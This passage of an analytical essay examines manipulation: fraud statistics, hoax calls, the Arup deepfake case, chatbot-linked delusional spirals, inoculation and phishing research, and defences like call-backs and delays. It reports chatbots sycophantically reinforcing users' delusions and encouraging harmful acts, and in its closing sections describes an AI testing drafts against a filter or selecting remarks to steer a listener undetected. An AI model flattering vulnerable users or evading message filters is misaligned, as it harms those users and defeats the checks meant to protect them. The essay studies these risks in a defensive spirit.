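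Police disagreed about the managers. A sergeant in Massachusetts saw them as victims, while a sheriff in Arizona called them "ignorant" and was willing to see them charged. Both could be partly right, because a caller can exploit a manager who should have known better.

### Savings moved to "safety"

Fraud provides many more cases. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, about half of it to investment scams, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Imposters took $3.5 billion. About $1 billion of that went to people impersonating businesses, often banks, and $920 million to people impersonating the government, according to Agostino (2026) in *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year*.

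The FBI collects separate figures through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, reports both the number of complaints and the losses, which is enough to calculate the average loss per complaint.

| Type of fraud | Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 2024 | 47,919 | $6.57 billion | $137,100 |
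| Investment | 2025 | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Government impersonation | 2024 | 17,367 | $405.6 million | $23,400 |
| Government impersonation | 2025 | 32,424 | $797.9 million | $24,600 |

These sums are far larger than anything at stake in the persuasion experiments. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* reports that victims moved money to "protect" it and often lost as much as they had available, although one might expect people to be harder to persuade when they have more to lose.

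The fake bank call helps explain this. Leaving the money where it was also seemed risky, so the retired woman only had to think the story more likely true than false to move it, whether the sum was $1,000 or $100,000. A larger sum would give her more reason to check the story first, but the caller kept her from doing so.

An investment fraudster can't use this trick, because the victim's money is safe if they do nothing. The man with the fraudulent bond had to be about 92% sure before buying made sense. Making someone that confident usually takes time, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says these frauds are often "long-term cons". Typically the fraudster spends weeks becoming the victim's friend or romantic partner, then introduces a fake trading website that shows the victim's balance rising steadily. Many victims test the site by withdrawing a small amount,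 and they receive the money, as Madoff's investors usually did when they made withdrawals.

Some victims then lose money again. Fake law firms and officials offer to recover the stolen money, and one group posed as IC3 staff. IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about such schemes in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. Someone who has learned to distrust trading websites may still trust a lawyer, and now has a stronger reason to hope the offer is genuine.

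The FBI also received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, says some of these involved cloned voices in calls about a relative in trouble. Even if all of that money had gone to investment fraudsters, it would be only about a tenth of what they took. Victims can't always tell whether a fraudster used AI, so the true share may be higher, but plenty of fraud evidently works without it.

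### How often a fraudster succeeds

In 2024, 38% of the people who reported a fraud to the FTC said they had lost money, up from 27% the year before. That percentage is higher than the success rate of fraud attempts, because people who lose money have more reason to file a report than people who hang up. Many victims also keep quiet out of shame, so total reported losses are lower than actual losses.

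Mass calling must have a very low success rate. Over three months in 2020, about 47% of Americans, including more than 100 million adults, got a recorded call from someone pretending to be the Social Security Administration. If a million of them had lost money, far more than the complaints suggest, the rate would still have been below 1%. But most of them ignored the recording and never spoke to a fraudster, so the low rate doesn't show how well people resist persuasion in a conversation.

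Lei Yu and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring the success rate of a personal approach. Posing as an invented government agency, they contacted 644 older people in the Chicago area, averaging about 85 years old. About 69% didn't engage, 15% engaged but expressed suspicion, and 16% engaged without apparent suspicion. Nobody lost money, and some of the last group would probably have backed out if asked for a large payment. Still, one in six is a high proportion, and a fraudster could then concentrate on those people.

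### The Arup transfers

A fraudster can also succeed with a listener who is suspicious from the start. In early 2024 the Arup employee, who worked in the engineering firm's Hong Kong office, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected fraud but put the doubts aside after joining a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee sent the $25.6 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Accounts differ on whether the faked video was live. Hong Kong police thought the fraudsters had prepared it from existing footage, and that the people on screen gave orders without really holding a conversation.

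False evidence can mislead someone who makes no mistake in reasoning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before the meeting the employee thought the request had a 20% chance of being genuine, and that a genuine request would certainly have led to such a meeting. If only one fraudster in 10,000 could fake a meeting like that, seeing it should raise the probability to 99.96%. If one in 20 could, it should raise the probability to only about 83%. The reasoning is the same in both cases, and only the estimate of how hard it is to fake a meeting differs. In early 2024 most careful people would probably have wrongly given an estimate closer to the first one.

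This doesn't fully excuse the decision. Even at 99.96%, the expected loss on $25.6 million is about $10,000, which easily justifies a ten-minute call to head office. The request for secrecy should also have counted against the story. But most of what went wrong was false evidence, and the same employee would have been right to trust a similar meeting ten years earlier. The restaurant managers had only a stranger's voice on the telephone, which anyone could have faked at any time, so their mistake is stronger evidence of a weakness in judgment.

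### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Some people have recently come to serious harm after talking to a chatbot that, unlike the fraudsters and the hoax caller, had no plan for them as far as anyone knows.

Chandra and colleagues begin their paper on delusional spirals with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. In early 2025 he was using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Given what he believed, escape was a reasonable goal, and these acts served it.

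Other things were affecting him besides the conversation. He was already taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality, and the *New York Times* reported that he had recently been through a difficult breakup. Nobody can say how the same conversation would have affected him without the drug and the breakup.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, became convinced that he had made a major mathematical discovery. *New York Times* reporters who studied his transcript found that he had spent about 300 hours with a chatbot over 21 days. He thought the discovery threatened computer security everywhere, so he tried to warn the authorities. Most people would admire his goal, but neither the discovery nor the threat was real.

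Brooks asked the chatbot for some kind of reality check more than 50 times, so he was not simply credulous, but it reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery when he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Until then he had been checking with the speaker whose reliability was in question, like a bank customer who asks a caller whether the call is genuine. Chandra and colleagues note that both he and Torres came to suspect their chatbots of flattering them but carried on anyway.

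### How common these episodes are

The best-known collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that a young Canadian, Etienne Brisson, set up in 2025. Chandra and colleagues cite a count of almost 300 cases. By March 2026 the group had collected stories from 22 countries, including accounts of 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, according to a *Guardian* article quoted in Irish Tech News (2026). Audience Intelligence, summarising a BBC investigation, gives a count of 414. The count grows as more people hear about the group and come forward, so the increase doesn't show that the episodes are becoming more common.

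Companies have much larger samples but know less about each person. Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for "disempowerment", meaning the potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* reports that they found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. This rate doesn't show how many people became deluded. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be 560,000 people, but the figure includes people who were already ill before using the app.

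Coincidence makes all of these numbers hard to interpret. About 27 in 100,000 people in the general population develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. Among 800 million people, that is more than 200,000 a year, even if chatbots have no effect. Many of them will have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand, and some will have talked about it obsessively. A few hundred reports are therefore not enough to show that chatbots have raised the overall rate.

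Individual transcripts can be better evidence of cause, because they show whether the delusion grew out of the chatbot's replies, as it seems to have done with Brooks. Doctors have also described patients with no earlier psychosis. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and his colleagues reported on one, a 26-year-old woman who came to believe, after long sessions with a chatbot, that she was communicating with her dead brother. She was, however, taking prescribed stimulants and had gone a long time without sleep. The Pulitzer Center describes Jim, who had a chaotic life but had never experienced psychosis or mania before he began talking to the chatbot Grok.

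Pierre says in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems. He says the person has typically been using a chatbot for hours on end, often instead of seeing other people, sleeping or even eating. Lack of sleep can cause psychotic symptoms by itself, though the conversation may be what keeps the person awake. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) says the number of cases appears to be small, "although no one really knows".

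Futurism described research on chat logs in which chatbots encouraged or assisted users' violent thoughts in a third of the relevant cases and actively discouraged them in only about a sixth. Many of the logs came from the Human Line Project, so the figures don't show how chatbots respond to the average user, and the researchers treated the violent conversations as edge cases.

### Harm from a speaker with no aim

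Messages count as an exploit only if the speaker would have sent them even knowing that they would leave the listener worse off. The hoax caller clearly meets that condition, but it is much less clear what the condition means for a chatbot. Presumably nobody at the company behind the chatbot wanted Torres to take more ketamine. The sycophantic bot that Chandra and colleagues simulated was not trying to convince the listener of anything, and real chatbots may also become agreeable without such a goal. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor explains that developers train models by rewarding responses that people like.

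One way to keep the condition is to treat it as a question about behaviour, but it would then cover things that don't exploit anyone. Researchers could add clear evidence of harm to a conversation and see if the chatbot still gave the same replies. If it did, it would meet the condition, whatever it did or didn't intend. A stopped clock would also meet it, because it shows the same time whether or not somebody is about to miss a flight because of it, and nobody would say that the clock exploited the passenger.

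These cases make more sense as examples of a vulnerability without an exploit, as when an accidentally damaged file crashes a program. The harm is just as real, but nobody chose the input in order to cause it.

The company that trains the chatbot can still be responsible, and it could also meet the condition. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its chatbot extremely sycophantic. If a company learned that such a version was feeding people's delusions and kept it because users liked it, the company would be sending the messages knowing their effect.

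These cases don't show that a speaker with a definite aim could easily do the same thing on purpose. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the listener, and Torres and Brooks ended up with very different beliefs. Somebody who wanted a particular person to hand over their house would have to talk them into something they weren't already inclined to do. Agreeing with them first could still help, though, and investment fraudsters already spend weeks being agreeable before they mention money.

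### Counting only the successes

Nearly all of these cases became known because the speaker succeeded, or because a chatbot conversation ended badly. They refute the claim that talk can never lead an ordinary adult into serious harm. But they don't show that the same words would work on a randomly chosen person, and further successes wouldn't show that either unless the failures were also counted.

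Speakers also select their listeners. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why fraudsters who promise a share of a secret fortune so often say they are from Nigeria, when that story is notorious. He argued that sending the email takes almost no effort but dealing with each reply takes a lot, so it helps the fraudster if an absurd story puts off sceptical people who would have backed out later. Suppose a fraudster emails a million people, 100 reply and 30 of them pay. He succeeds in 30% of his conversations but with only 0.003% of the people he approached. Someone who read only the 30 successful conversations might think he could persuade almost anyone, even though most people would have deleted his first email.

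The records can also understate speakers' success, because some victims never learn they were deceived and others tell nobody. This matters most for small or gradual losses, since people usually notice when their savings have gone.

Better records could settle some of this. McDonald's lawyers documented the hoax calls that worked. If they had also asked every restaurant whether a man claiming to be a police officer had called and failed to persuade anyone, we would have a fair idea of how persuasive he was.

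## Whether manipulation can be reliably prevented

McDonald's could have warned its restaurants about the hoax police caller, and a warning would probably have stopped some of the calls. Whether that counts as reliable prevention depends on who must be protected. If everyone must be protected, a defence that fails one person in 1,000 is not good enough, because it would leave 100,000 victims among 100 million people. If protecting most people is enough, most are already safe from most frauds because they hang up. The easiest standard to meet is protecting one prepared person in one decision, such as a woman who resolved years ago never to move money because of a phone call.

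### The price of not listening

A person can't be persuaded by a message she never hears, so avoiding the message meets even the strictest standard of prevention. Hearing it and resolving to ignore it is less safe, because the speaker may weaken her resolve. Both defences also deprive her of whatever she would have gained from honest speakers.

Suppose a woman gets calls about her bank account and can't tell the honest ones from the fraudulent ones. Acting on an honest call saves her $50 on average, and acting on a fraudulent one costs her $5,000. If h is the share of calls that are honest, acting on every call gains her an average of h × $50 − (1 − h) × $5,000 per call. This is positive only if h is above 5,000/5,050, or about 99%, so she should ignore all the calls if more than one in 101 is fraudulent. In general, if an honest call gains her g and a fraudulent one loses her L, she should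 act on the calls only if h is greater than L/(g + L).

Better judgment helps her less than one might expect. The table shows what share of calls must be honest for her to gain from listening in three cases: she acts on every call, she detects 80% of the fraudulent ones, or she always rings the bank first. Ringing the bank takes $2 worth of her time and always reveals whether the call is honest.

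| Loss from a fraudulent call | Acts on every call | Sees through 80% of frauds | Rings the bank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| $500 | 91% | 67% | 4% |
| $5,000 | 99% | 95% | 4% |
| $50,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 4% |

Fraudsters can also exploit a refusal to listen. Some tell their victims that the staff at the local bank branch are under investigation and cannot be trusted. A victim who believes this will ignore the one person who could stop the payment.

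### Epistemic learned helplessness

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended a milder form of refusal in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history, and thought Velikovsky was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and thought they were obviously right, and then he thought the same of the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, some of them almost as persuasive, who contradicted each other. Noah's Flood, for example, can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone offers him a brilliant argument against their views, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

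As in Armstrong's test, he reasons that being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true if false arguments convince him as often as true ones. This holds only if the two rates are equal. If true arguments convinced him 90% of the time and false ones 60%, a convincing argument should raise a probability of 5% to about 7%. The change is small, but a long series of independent arguments could add up to a large one.

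Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He thinks the average uneducated person shouldn't, because politicians, dodgy businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could argue them into anything. He also speculates that educated people, engineers especially, are overrepresented among terrorists partly because they have never suffered for believing a clever argument.

Alexander accepts that the policy also blocks true arguments. He says that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but they are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. The policy protects whatever a person happened to believe first. In some circles, for example, he says that the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

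Deferring to respected people is also risky. A law student who commented on the essay had been studying eugenics, whose supporters included eminent scientists and lawyers with very convincing arguments. When the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in 1927, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. He may have had a good argument or simply refused to be persuaded by the other side.

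The policy also does little against impostors. Someone who ignores clever arguments but trusts the proper authorities is well protected from Velikovsky, but fake bank officials and fake policemen rely on that trust.

### Inoculation against misleading techniques

Psychological inoculation is meant to improve people's judgment, so that they don't have to choose between believing everything and believing nothing. Modeled on vaccination, it warns people that somebody may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the trick, and explains what is wrong with it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds, each covering one technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. The examples were humorous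 and non-political to avoid putting viewers on the defensive.

In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, participants watched one of these videos or a neutral one, then rated ten invented social media posts, about half of which used the technique. In the first five experiments, the videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from each other). The effect on which posts people were willing to share was smaller, at 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations, and for two of the five videos it could have been due to chance.

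Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, they showed some of the viewers a headline and asked which technique it used. They collected 22,632 answers from these viewers and a matched group who hadn't seen the videos. The viewers did better, but by at most about 4.5 percentage points, just below the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them.

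All of these tests asked people to look for manipulation, which people don't usually do when they browse social media. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested the emotional-language video in a simulated feed, where 3,832 people across four experiments scrolled, liked and shared as they normally would. The video had no detectable effect on sharing when the feed contained real tweets, but these can be emotional without being manipulative, so sharing them may have been reasonable. It also had no detectable effect when the feed contained invented posts designed to manipulate through several techniques. It reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when emotional language was the sole technique in the feed, and then by 0.16 standard deviations.

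Inoculation may also make people more suspicious of all news, true or false. In the online game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes learning the tricks of misinformation. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) concluded in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* that the game helped players resist real viral posts that used those tricks. However, *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) describes a re-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who measured the ability to tell true news from false separately from a general reluctance to believe any news. In all but two cases, the game increased the reluctance without improving the ability.

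Suppose a player believes 70 of 100 true headlines and 40 of 100 false ones before the game, and 60 and 30 afterwards. By the usual statistical measure, she is no better at telling true headlines from false ones. She believes ten fewer falsehoods but also ten fewer truths, which is a milder form of refusing to listen. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each falsehood would have done.

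The wider evidence on inoculation is also unsettled. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, raise serious doubts about the only study they know of that tries to combine results from every kind of inoculation. Many people may also not want to be inoculated. Johnson and Madsen (2024), in *Inoculation hesitancy*, found that participants thought they were better than average at spotting misinformation and that others would benefit more from inoculation.

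### Phishing training and warnings

Phishing emails are designed to get the reader to click on a harmful link or hand over a password, and many employers train staff to resist them. Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. Over eight months they sent ten simulated phishing emails and randomly assigned employees to get different kinds of training, or none, when they fell for one. Those who got training fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who didn't. Employees who had recently completed the required annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

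The content of the email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end, more than half of the employees had fallen for at least one email. Most closed the training page within a minute, so the study is better evidence of what training achieves in a busy hospital than of what an attentive student could learn. Still, employers have to protect busy employees, and an attacker may need to fool only one of them.

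Warnings about a specific fraud have had better results. Susanne Scheibe and colleagues (2014) telephoned past fraud victims and warned them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant with telemarketing experience called them with a fake offer. A smaller share of people accepted outright if they had been warned, whether about the same scam or a different one. The warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but its effect faded with time. No real money was at stake, so the experiment couldn't show how many of the people who still accepted would have lost money.

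Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to do very little to make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that the author was an AI, others that the author was a human expert, and the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everybody believed the label they saw. The arguments shifted opinion by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift. Ignoring the label may be reasonable, since an argument about how to pay student athletes is no worse because a machine wrote it.

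Knowing that a speaker intends to persuade is more useful, especially if the listener has time to prepare. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears had teenagers listen to a talk against letting teenagers drive. Those who learned the topic ten minutes beforehand changed their minds less than those who learned it just before the talk, presumably because they had used the time to think of objections. But these listeners already had a strong opinion and a reason to defend it. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people knew that their partner might not be helpful, and the AI still misled many of them. In the chatbot simulations by Chandra and colleagues, knowing about possible bias and limiting the bot to true facts both reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

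### Call-backs, delays and a second person

Google's defence against phishing doesn't depend on employees recognising it. In 2017 the company began requiring them to use a physical security key to log in. The key responds only to the genuine website's address, so an employee who is completely fooled by a fake page still can't give it everything an attacker needs. In 2018 Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the change. This is the company's own claim, but the result is very different from the hospital's. The keys have to be bought, and losing one causes some trouble. A key also doesn't protect somebody who logs in to their real bank and sends the money themselves.

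Ringing back on a known number is the nearest equivalent for a phone call. It takes a few minutes, and the listener doesn't have to judge the caller's voice or story. But the call has to reach someone other than the original caller. British fraudsters used to stay on the line after the victim put down a landline phone, play a recorded dialling tone, and answer when the victim "rang the bank". Phone companies responded by shortening the time a caller could hold the line open, so in this case a company could repair the flaw. Ringing back is little use against a fake investment firm, because the fraudsters will answer its phone.

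A delay removes the false urgency that many frauds depend on. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to take up to 72 hours longer than usual to process a payment if they have reason to suspect fraud. Many American states let financial advisers hold suspicious withdrawals by older clients. Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi (2020) compared states that adopted such laws at different times and found a modest fall in suspected financial abuse of older people. The laws also encourage advisers to report their suspicions, so the delay may explain only part of the fall.

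Delays also hold up honest payments, and a late transfer can make somebody lose a house. Delays help most when the victim would calm down or talk to someone in the meantime. A person who has spent two months falling in love with an investment fraudster will probably still want to pay after a three-day delay. Singapore passed a law in 2025 that lets the police restrict such a person's bank account for 30 days at a time, against their wishes. That may save their pension, but it also lets the state overrule adults about their own money, sometimes when the adult is right.

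Requiring a second person's consent would work very well if people made independent mistakes. A fraudster who can fool one person in five would then fool both people only once in 25 attempts. But the same faked video meeting might have fooled two Arup employees as easily as one, and in Kentucky the assistant manager brought in a second person who did far more harm than she had. The second person should therefore check the story separately instead of joining the call. The arrangement also takes away some of the first person's privacy and control over their own affairs, and it can do serious harm if the second person is a relative, because relatives commit a good deal of the financial abuse of older people.

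Ginis and Klein worried that nobody would pay for prevention, but since October 2024 British payment firms have had to refund most victims of transfer fraud up to £85,000. This gives banks a reason to invest in prevention, although the refunds themselves don't stop anyone from being manipulated.

### What Cohen's proof implies

Computer science has an exact result about the limits of prevention. A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can examine every other program and always determine correctly whether it is a virus. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, did exist. Somebody could then write a program that does the following:

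1. It runs D on a copy of itself.
2. If D classifies it as a virus, it infects nothing, so D was wrong.
3. If D classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs, so D was wrong again.

D is wrong either way, so it can't be perfect. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs this result with another classic one, that undetectable viruses exist.

Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the proof shows only that every detector makes a mistake on some program, and a detector could still be right nearly all the time. A detector that flagged every program would even miss no viruses. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could check them all, although even a tiny computer has more states than the universe has atoms.

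A paragraph of text can't run a filter on itself and change its effect accordingly, the way Cohen's program does, but the speaker can do something similar. An AI system with a copy of the filter could test thousands of manipulative drafts and send one that passes. In Cohen's simple example of this sort of evasion, a detector recognises a virus by its first line, 1234567, and the attacker changes the line to 123456. He concluded that attackers can always find a way round a particular detector, although defenders can always find a way to detect a particular virus. KataGo's developers had much the same experience with the ring attack.

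Filters for human speech can't always detect manipulation from the words alone. A bank and a fraudster can send exactly the same message, that somebody is using your account and you should act now. A filter that examines only the words must treat the two messages alike, so it will be wrong about one of them, however powerful it is. It would need other information, such as where each message came from. Cohen found a related problem with computer programs. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form that a computer can run, counts as a virus by his definition when it compiles a new version of itself, but that behaviour alone doesn't show whether anyone is misusing it.

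Even a very accurate filter can be hard to use if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million messages are manipulative, and the filter catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 990 manipulative messages and 9,990 honest ones, so only about one warning in 11 will be correct. People tend to stop paying attention to warnings when most of them are false alarms.

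Cohen's analysis also suggests what to do when detection fails. According to Cohen, a system can potentially be protected only if it limits or prevents sharing, or can't run general programs, and only limited sharing is practical. Evans describes a related method, in which a suspicious program is allowed to run but has to write to temporary copies of files, so it can't do lasting damage. A one-day payment delay protects a person in a similar way. Even if the caller convinces her completely, she can change her mind that day and keep her money.

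### The debate over Christiano's story

Some writers hope that everyone will eventually have an AI system that screens messages for them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed this idea with a reader after publishing *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in 2021. In the story, AI systems run an economy that people no longer understand. People train other AI systems to warn them of dangers, but these systems can always find something frightening. Eventually nobody can tell real dangers from imaginary ones, and people grow numb to the warnings.

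The reader asked why everyone in the story didn't first go mad from AI-powered propaganda. Christiano replied that most people would never see it. He imagined ignoring messages from strangers and having automated systems read the rest first and tell him what effect each was meant to have. Senders would put down deposits or accept legal liability, so an attacker would lose something even if the attack was only noticed later. Christiano expected the people easiest to manipulate to lose their influence over events for a while, which is a considerable drawback.

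Christiano's main argument was that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as creating one. If the attacker's AI generates 1,000 messages and picks the one most likely to make him do something he would regret, an equally capable AI on his side can make the same prediction and warn him. He also thought each kind of attack had a matching remedy. His AI can explain the error in a false claim, or help him stick to his chosen policy on threats if the message contains one.

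This depends on the two sides being equally capable, and a pensioner with a free app might not be as capable as a well-funded gang. The defender also needs to know what the attacker knows. In the fake bank call, the attacker knows he doesn't work for the bank, and the defender can't find that out without checking, however skilled at reading messages. Christiano himself thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, although it didn't seem particularly hard in principle.

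The reader then proposed a harder case, in which an AI system imitates an ordinary conversation about philosophy or how people should live, but chooses every remark to lead the listener to a particular conclusion. The conclusion may be wrong, but neither the listener nor their AI can find the mistake, because people don't agree on how to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad. The retired woman can ring her bank to ask whether a thief is using her account, but she has no similar way to check whether she owes her savings to her children or to strangers in greater need.

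A defender might still notice a pattern. Suppose that honest remarks are equally likely to favour leaving the money to the children or to strangers. If the attacker thinks of four natural remarks each time and picks the one that best favours strangers, his remark will favour them 15 times out of 16. Ten remarks in a row favouring strangers would occur in about one in 1,000 honest conversations, but in about half of the attacker's. The defender would then have good reason to suspect him and discount what he said.

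That works only if the defender already knows that honest remarks would be evenly divided. If the case for giving to strangers really is much stronger, honest remarks might also favour it 15 times out of 16, and the two conversations would look the same. Christiano accepted that a defender could have this difficulty, since only the attacker sees the rejected remarks. He thought it could arise only when the right answer depends on something other people know but the listener and their AI don't, or when the listener wants other people to have a say in the answer. Questions about values may meet one of these conditions quite often.

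Christiano suggested putting off such questions until the dangerous period was over, and meanwhile not treating messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. This is epistemic learned helplessness again, but temporary and limited to one subject. The reader saw a danger in automating it. If a filter flags any opinion it predicts an uncompromised person wouldn't hold, people who change their minds for good but unusual reasons will look like victims of an attack. Their friends' filters may then block them, and moral progress would depend on what the filters' designers could foresee.

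The woman with the savings can partly protect herself without settling the philosophical question. She can wait a few months before changing her will, and meanwhile talk to people she knows who want different things from her. Waiting won't show whether the argument was sound, but if she does change her will, she can easily change it back while she is alive. If the speaker had persuaded her to give the money away at once, she couldn't rely on getting it back.
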